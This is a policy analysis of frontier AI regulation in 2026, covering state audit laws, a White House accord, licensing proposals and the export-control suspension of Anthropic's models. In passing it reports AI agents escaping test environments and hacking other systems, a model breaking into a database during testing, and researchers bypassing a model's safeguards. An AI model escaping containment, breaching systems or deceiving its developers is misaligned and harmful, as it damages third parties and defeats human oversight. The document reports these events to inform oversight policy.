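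The table follows the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
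| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

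Industry influenced all three laws. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million and a ban on releasing models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but gave up both in negotiations with the governor. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that AI companies backed the Illinois bill, which passed by 110 to 0 and 52 to 5. The companies' support could mean that the audit duty is reasonable or that they expect little trouble from it.

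The definition of an incident leaves a serious gap. In Illinois, theft of weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When Claude Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database during a test, nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic would therefore probably not have had to report the break-in under these rules, even though it was one of the most informative events of the year.

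### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Its four parts are controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

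The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce by that date how they will introduce technical controls, such as controls to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

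The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because the companies have four weeks to hire auditors, but the internal standards that the auditors could check against may not exist until a month later.

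*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, still calls the accord a positive step in many ways. The accord brings some audits forward by a year compared with Illinois, but its signatories don't include Microsoft, Amazon, or any of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

### Criticisms of the audit rules

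Under the Illinois law, as in the old Gujarat system, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on payment by result removes the most direct incentive, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois requires publication, which gives some protection because a later disaster could expose a careless auditor, but the developer makes the redactions. A better solution would be for the state to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Illinois will already charge large developers fees to pay for administering the law, and could fund audits the same way.

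Critics can also say that the standards are weak. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the act, which largely means following a framework the developer wrote itself, so a company that promises less can comply more easily. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Illinois also requires developers to publish and justify any important change to their framework within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a company weakens its commitments. These are good reasons to start with companies' own promises, but weaker reasons to keep them as the only standard once auditors have learned what good practice looks like.

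The shortage of auditors may be the most urgent problem. Latham & Watkins observe that financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers often lack audit experience or the required independence. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor warns that auditors who do the work properly risk being undercut by those who don't unless there is a credible market. Prices in Gujarat suggest the warning is realistic. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, like the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Few developers are large enough to need an audit, so a small profession could serve them by 2028, but four weeks in December 2026 is very little time to find good auditors.

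The most basic objection to disclosure is that it changes nothing. Much of what companies disclose doesn't reach the public, because the California Legislature exempted from the state's public-records law both incident reports and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of models. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details could help attackers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also presents disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need.

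The events of 2026 are better evidence that disclosure can change what companies do. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to look for and find incidents of its own. Duball reports that such incidents helped to bring about the September accord, and that OpenAI now faces a class action over the break-in. Disclosure changed what companies did largely because competitors, politicians and lawyers could use the information.

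### Acting on a finding

An auditor can report that a model's safeguards don't work, but can't delay its release, switch it off or compensate anyone it harms. Before the trial in Gujarat, the regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, which left auditors with little reason to write better reports. Industry then asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following them up.

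Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them. An outside auditor who raised the same concerns with no more authority than those employees could have been ignored too.

Illinois's attorney general can sue, but the highest fine for a first violation equals about 13 minutes of Anthropic's recent spending on computing. A fine of that size matters mainly because of the bad publicity, and the accord has no fines. Customers and insurers can apply more pressure. A government department could refuse to buy from a developer with a poor audit, and an insurer could charge that developer more or decline to cover it. Legislators can go further. Some bills would use auditors to support a power to block releases, and the European Commission can already inspect models and restrict their sale.

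An audit needs stronger enforcement behind it when the faults it finds can't be fixed after release. If a hosted model's filter is weak, the developer can repair it after the audit, and a deadline backed by a serious fine may be enough. If an auditor finds that an open-weight model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the finding is useful only if it arrives before publication and someone has the authority to stop the release.

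## Licensing and approval before release

Requiring approval before release lets officials keep a dangerous model off the market, which auditors can't do. Officials can also block a safe model or delay its release for months. Whether a government should have this power depends largely on how much harm a model could do before anyone managed to withdraw it.

### From registration to a licence

People use "licensing" for several arrangements that differ mainly in what happens if the authority does nothing. A developer that only has to register or give notice can release its model as soon as it has done so. Under a waiting period, it can release the model when the period ends unless the authority objects. Under an approval rule, it can't release the model until the authority approves.

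| Form | What the developer must do | If the authority does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Put itself or its model on an official list | The developer can carry on | US drug factories, which register every year |
| Notification | Tell the authority about a particular model | The developer can carry on | The EU's two-week notice for models above its computing threshold |
| Waiting period | Give notice, then hold off for a fixed time | It can go ahead when the time is up | First trials of a new drug in people in the US (30 days) |
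| Approval of a model | Show that the model meets a standard | It can't release the model | Sale of a new drug in the US |
| Licence for a developer | Show that the company is fit to do the work, and stay fit | It can't start the work | Banking |

Licensing developers suits dangers that come from how a company works, such as poor security around its model weights, while approving each model suits dangers that come from what the model can do. Licensing also wastes less time, because a licensed company can release ten models without ten applications. But an official who can revoke the licence can stop all of a company's work with one decision, which is a much bigger threat than refusing a single model.

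### One model's path through approval

Suppose a company wants to release Heron, an imaginary hosted model that is very good at finding software flaws. The law forbids releasing such models without approval and gives the regulator 60 days to decide.

The company applies on 1 March. It gives the regulator its test results (including how many attempts each one took), a description of its safeguards, and access to Heron with the filters on and off. The regulator has ten days to ask for anything missing. Without that limit, it could pause the review period at any time by calling the application incomplete.

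Government testers then spend six weeks on the model. With the filters off, Heron completes a long simulated attack in six tries out of ten, well above the rate for any model that attackers can download. With the filters on, 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests get through, and the published standard allows 10. On 30 April the regulator approves Heron on conditions. Anyone may use it for ordinary programming, but until the filters meet the standard, only security firms that the company has checked may ask for working attack code. The approval lasts a year.

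The company thinks that 12 of the 20 requests were harmless and appeals to a panel of outside experts. The company loses sales while the panel deliberates, but the regulator loses nothing, so the appeal needs a deadline as well. If the panel upholds the decision, the company can go to court, but Heron could easily fall behind the frontier before the case ends.

In July the company wants to fix a fault in the filter, let Heron browse the web, and allow it to work on a task for ten hours instead of one. Requiring a new approval for every change would delay the repair along with the risky upgrades, but requiring none would let a company win approval for a weak version and strengthen it the next day. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly solves this problem for medical devices that contain AI by letting a maker have a plan for future changes approved along with the device. The maker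 can then make those changes without applying again. Heron's plan could cover repairs and small updates, while a longer working time would need new tests because it might let the model finish attacks it previously left unfinished.

### Before training, internal use or release

A regulator who examines models only before public release would have missed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, since those agents were still in internal training and testing. Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the break-in by seeking rules on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for examinations before companies deploy models, whether internally or externally.

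The Ban Superintelligence Act would go furthest. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies to get permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before doing any work on "advanced" AI. The department's head would define "advanced" and could change the definition. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison.

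Before training, there is no model to test. An official can check whether the company protects its model weights, has cut off the training machines from the internet, and will stop to test the model at set points. These practices concern the company and change little from one run to the next, so a developer's licence can cover them. Approving each run separately would mostly repeat the same checks, and the official would still have to guess what the run will produce.

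By the time a company uses a model internally, the first tests are possible, and its staff may give the model wide access to code and computers. A short waiting period with a containment check seems about right at this stage. Public release of a hosted model adds many more users, some of them hostile, but the developer can still withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, publication is the last point at which anyone can restrict it. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal treats open release as deployment. Developers would have to go through government testing first or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

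### How the United States came to approve models

Until the spring of 2026, the White House dismissed concerns about AI's risks to national security and mostly tried to override state AI safety laws. Its position shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April, as Bullock recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Officials disagreed about what to do. President Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to concern that the order would hurt American competitiveness.

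The narrower Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed on 2 June. It sets up a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials would then choose those partners together.

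The order also expressly states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials can still block a model using powers they already had under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to suspend Anthropic's models.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners and shared their identities with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working towards general release as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees the events of these 12 days as a practice of government approval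 for public releases.

The government had respectable reasons for the order. Mythos could both find vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time attackers need (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Early access gives officials and selected defenders a head start on repairs. The order also provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs, and for help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that can't afford their own specialists. There is also a case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to do badly on known questions and so escape review.

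The weakness is in how officials used their influence. OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's best models, so refusing would have been risky even though the order described cooperation as voluntary. No framework existed at the time, and the administration has still not published the one due at the start of August. On 4 August five Democratic senators complained of "unpredictable oversight" and opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark R. Warner, 2026). In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they asked which legal powers the administration meant to use and which officials decide on a release.

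"Licensing in fact" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 episode, though not the order's text. OpenAI had to wait for approval, as it would under a licensing law, but there was no published standard, no deadline and no way to appeal. A formal system could have taken longer than 12 days, but the next developer would at least have known what to expect.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By September, senators were discussing a statutory power to block releases. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The three main bills three months later would each create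 a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
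| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Release | Forbidden until the regulator approves | The model must meet government standards; the commerce secretary can block it | Allowed, unless the government blocks the model |
| Reach before release | Centres on release | Covers internal use, human oversight and the pace of development | No binding federal safety standards |

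MONITOR is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Schiff had argued in September that Congress should require independent monitors inside every company, not only those that volunteer (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

FRONTIER began in July as a bipartisan bill led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who has not formally joined the revised version. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports among the July bill's duties, which grow with the size of the developer. In remarks carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, backed that bill, arguing that fixed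 rules go out of date whereas competing verifiers can adapt. But if developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers will compete partly on leniency, the same problem that Gujarat's factories exposed.

SAFE AI would avoid that by using government testers. It would also let CAISI require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep humans meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. A limit on inputs looks workable, because an inspector can count chips or the hours that AI agents spend on research. A limit on capability growth is much harder to obey, because a developer may not know how much a training run will improve a model's abilities until the run ends.

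The sponsors describe the bill's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by less than nine months, so the models that prompted the bill will be outdated before its standards apply.

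Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the company's confidential draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. The government would have to show that the model is dangerous, so uncertainty would favour release, whereas under MONITOR it counts against release because the developer needs approval. Anthropic's approach has an obvious advantage for a company with a model to sell, but it also protects against officials who would delay a model out of caution or dislike.

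Any of these systems needs people who can do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on an earlier House draft, warned that neither the methods for measuring loss of control nor the certified assessors existed, and that developing them would take years. Epoch AI's projections imply that more than fifty new models above 10^26 operations will appear each year between 2027 and 2030. If each review took one specialist a year, the regulator would need more than fifty specialists for new models alone, and more to review changes to models it had already approved.

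### Release first in the European Union

A developer doesn't need the European Commission's permission to release a model. If the model exceeds the computing threshold, the developer has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act allow it to test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

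This approach does not delay developers who behave well, and it gives the Commission evidence from real use, which examiners do not have before release. But it is slow to respond when something goes wrong. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, because their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI had disclosed its case on 21 July, more than four months earlier.

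The Commission may also find that it lacks the power to act. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the break-ins fall under this exemption. If they are right, European law is weakest at the stage when the worst events of 2026 happened. A duty to contain models during testing would close that gap without requiring anyone to approve a release.

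### The case for licensing and its critics

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out the early case for licensing. It argues that frontier models differ from ordinary products in three ways: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm, and the abilities spread quickly once a model is out. It therefore proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and an authority that could enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release or even the development of frontier models. But it supports considering licences only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate.

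Events since then support their description of the problem better than they support the remedy. Anthropic's pre-release audits missed how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave, and a government examiner running the same tests would probably have approved it. Requiring approval stops only the dangers that examiners can find, and a mistaken approval may reassure customers who would otherwise have been careful.

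Critics worry most about competition. Preparing an application costs roughly the same for a large developer as for a small one. If it costs $5 million, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 25% for a start-up with $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but then a dangerous model from a small company goes unexamined. A review also uses up a developer's lead. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so a 60-day review takes up about a third to half of a closed model's lead over them. The loss is smaller if defenders can use the model during the review, as Executive Order 14409 envisages.

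Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is another danger. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, when it was the clear leader and licensing would have made newcomers get permission to compete. A company can profit from a good rule, so this doesn't make licensing wrong. Capture can also happen without lobbying, because officials depend on developers for expertise. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation partly blamed this delegation. SAFE AI's embedded testers would be government employees, which helps, but they would work every day among the people whose product they can block.

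### What drug approval teaches about errors

For decades, drug regulators have approved some harmful products and held back some useful ones, and economists have tried to measure the harm from each kind of error.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the safety evidence weak. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected some 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. The waiting period kept the drug off the American market because one official persisted. In 1962 Congress changed the default so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it,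 and companies had to prove that it worked as well as that it was safe.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's effect on consumers in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced over 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used earlier sales to estimate what would have happened without the law, and found that the share of ineffective drugs had not fallen much. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines. The people it hurt were hard to identify, because nobody knows which patients the missing drugs would have cured.

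Later work weakened this conclusion without overturning it. The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly. They found that by the late 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, so regulation explained only part of the decline. The FDA also reviewed more than 3,400 products from before 1962 and by 1984 had judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. Consumers had evidently wasted more money on ineffective drugs than Peltzman thought.

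Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA has agreed to review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 to drugs the FDA later withdrew on safety grounds. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems than other drugs. For AI too, a deadline does the most good when the regulator has enough staff to meet it without rushing.

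The case for requiring approval before release is stronger for AI than for drugs in one respect. A bad drug mostly harms the person who takes it, who has reason to be careful, while a model that helps an attacker harms strangers, and customers won't stop buying it to protect those strangers. But approval is harder to apply to AI. A drug trial has an agreed method and a clear outcome, whereas a tester who fails to find a dangerous ability in a model may not have tried the right thing. A developer may also update a model every few weeks, while a drug changes little after approval.

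### Approval or a power of recall

The alternative to approval is to let developers release models after an audit and to give someone the power to withdraw them. Representative Ted Lieu's bill is of this kind. Developers would need a way to shut their models down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). What approval adds is protection in the period before a recall takes effect:

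extra harm avoided by approval = chance the model is dangerous × chance the review finds the danger × harm done before a recall works

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a review would detect the danger three times out of four. The review takes 60 days, and the delay costs the developer and its customers $1 million a day, or $60 million in total. If the developer hosts the model and could switch it off after $1 billion of harm, requiring approval prevents an expected $15 million of harm, which is less than the delay costs. If the model's weights are open, it can't be recalled, and the harm might reach $20 billion. Approval then prevents an expected $300 million of harm. With these invented figures, approval is worth the delay if a dangerous model would do more than $4 billion of harm before it could be stopped.

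The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest for open-weight models that are clearly more capable in a dangerous field than any model people can already download. The harm would be grave and would fall on third parties, and no milder measure can undo the release of the weights. The hardest condition to meet is that nothing comparable is already available, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and Congress can't make their developers wait for American approval. Requiring approval for an American model that is months behind the Chinese ones would burden its developer and protect almost nobody, so the law should exempt models that add little to what people can already download.

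For most hosted models, an audit and a tested power to recall the model work as well as approval and are less burdensome, with a short waiting period added for models that score highest on hacking tests. The exception is a hosted model that could do irreversible harm in a single conversation, for instance by giving a novice the missing steps for a biological weapon. Switching the model off wouldn't remove the novice's knowledge, so a government has good reason to require working safeguards before anyone can use the model.

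Even in these cases, requiring approval is justified only if the law provides what OpenAI lacked in June: a standard developers can read, a deadline, written reasons, and an appeal decided before the model is outdated. The requirement should also lapse for any class of model once equally capable weights are available everywhere, because delaying a release would no longer protect anyone.

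## Suspending or limiting access to a model

A government without the power to approve models before release may still be able to cut off access to one afterwards. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026 in a letter that relied on export rules written mainly for goods, software and technical designs.

### How an export control reaches a hosted model

Under US law, sharing information within the country can count as an export. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an engineer in California shows such information to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A chip company may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer in its own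 office can read certain designs.

The Commerce Department normally publishes lists of what it controls, but it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

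It is less clear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main requirements took effect. Some answers, such as instructions for building an attack tool, could also count as technology. But the letter named the models and didn't mention any particular kind of answer.

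Ordinary access is the hardest of the three to call an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

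The government's best reply is that someone who collects enough of a model's answers can reproduce some of its abilities, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but exempts the compiled version that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make a compiled program an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with a model one. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

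R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints. This is a good argument against trying to control weights that people have already downloaded, but a hosted model can be controlled at the provider's servers. The difficulty is telling which users are foreign, partly because many requests reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a sales or coding tool may pass on a foreign employee's request automatically. A provider with a few hours to exclude all foreigners may therefore have to suspend access for every user.

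### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of security partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

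On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also rents computers to it, told officials that its researchers had got past those safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter followed late that afternoon, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

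Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at over 100. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 remained subject to controls. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

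The two sides disagree about why this happened. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a serious way around the model's safeguards. In his account, officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House officials described the order as a last resort after hours of talks. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could get round the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

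Officials may have had another motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The article gives no evidence for the suspicion, and Anthropic says officials never raised it in their talks about the bypass.

Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with this kind of bypass, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This argument is strong because Anthropic and most safety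 researchers expect every current model to have some narrow bypass.

The only outside expert known to have read the Amazon report at the time was Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability specialist who later criticised the developers' testing practices. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the report described normal defensive work and should never have led to an export control. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped renegotiate an international agreement whose 2013 wording had accidentally put defensive security work under export controls. But Anthropic chose to show her the report, and her judgement doesn't cover whatever the other five companies told officials. According to Fox Business, the administration believes the bypass unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, which is much more serious than anything Moussouris or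 Anthropic describes.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was about half right, since the new filter blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also causes more harmless requests to be refused. Security professionals had already complained that Fable's original safeguards blocked routine defensive work.

No public record shows who said what on the telephone, but the technical dispute is better documented. Weaker models completed the same tasks in tests, and Anthropic reports that CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In July the research group FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood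 the attempts, while getting past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. FAR.AI tested Fable after Anthropic had improved it, so the result doesn't show how the June version would have performed. It does suggest that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more urgent cases for a government worried about bypasses.

### The order and the six conditions

The order clearly meets the condition of grave harm to others, and nothing that came out later weakens that conclusion. Officials knew on 12 June that models of this class could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, and an attack on a hospital or power company would hurt people who had never used the model.

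The evidence of added risk was uncertain on 12 June and weak by the end of the month. Officials had a report of a bypass and could reasonably fear that it would lead to a wider one. But Anthropic said publicly that day that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and government testers could probably have checked this claim in a day or two. An official told Axios that other models caused less concern because none surpassed the level of Mythos. That is a good reason to guard abilities at that level, but Anthropic's tests indicate that the reported method didn't unlock them.

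Whether the order would reduce harm depended on whether attackers could get the abilities they wanted from other models. Many other models could do the tasks in the Amazon report, but none available to attackers matched the full abilities of Mythos, so a shutdown would have prevented real harm if a wide bypass had existed. Nationality was also a poor way to identify dangerous users. As written, the order cut off British hospitals but let American criminals keep using Fable, and the criminals lost access only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone. Moussouris wrote in July that the suspension had inconvenienced Chinese developers but hadn't slowed them down, though it was too soon to be sure.

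The case for suspension rather than a milder measure is weakest for Mythos 5. The bypass concerned Fable's filters, whereas Mythos had fewer filters to bypass and was available only to selected partners. Suspending Mythos needed a separate reason, such as the suspected Chinese access, and the government never gave one publicly. Fable is a closer call because the improved filter didn't exist yet. But Fable already passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could perhaps have used a cruder, broader filter for a few days. This would have disrupted programmers' work but let people keep using Fable for other tasks. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused any fix, officials had at least tried a milder course before they sent the letter.

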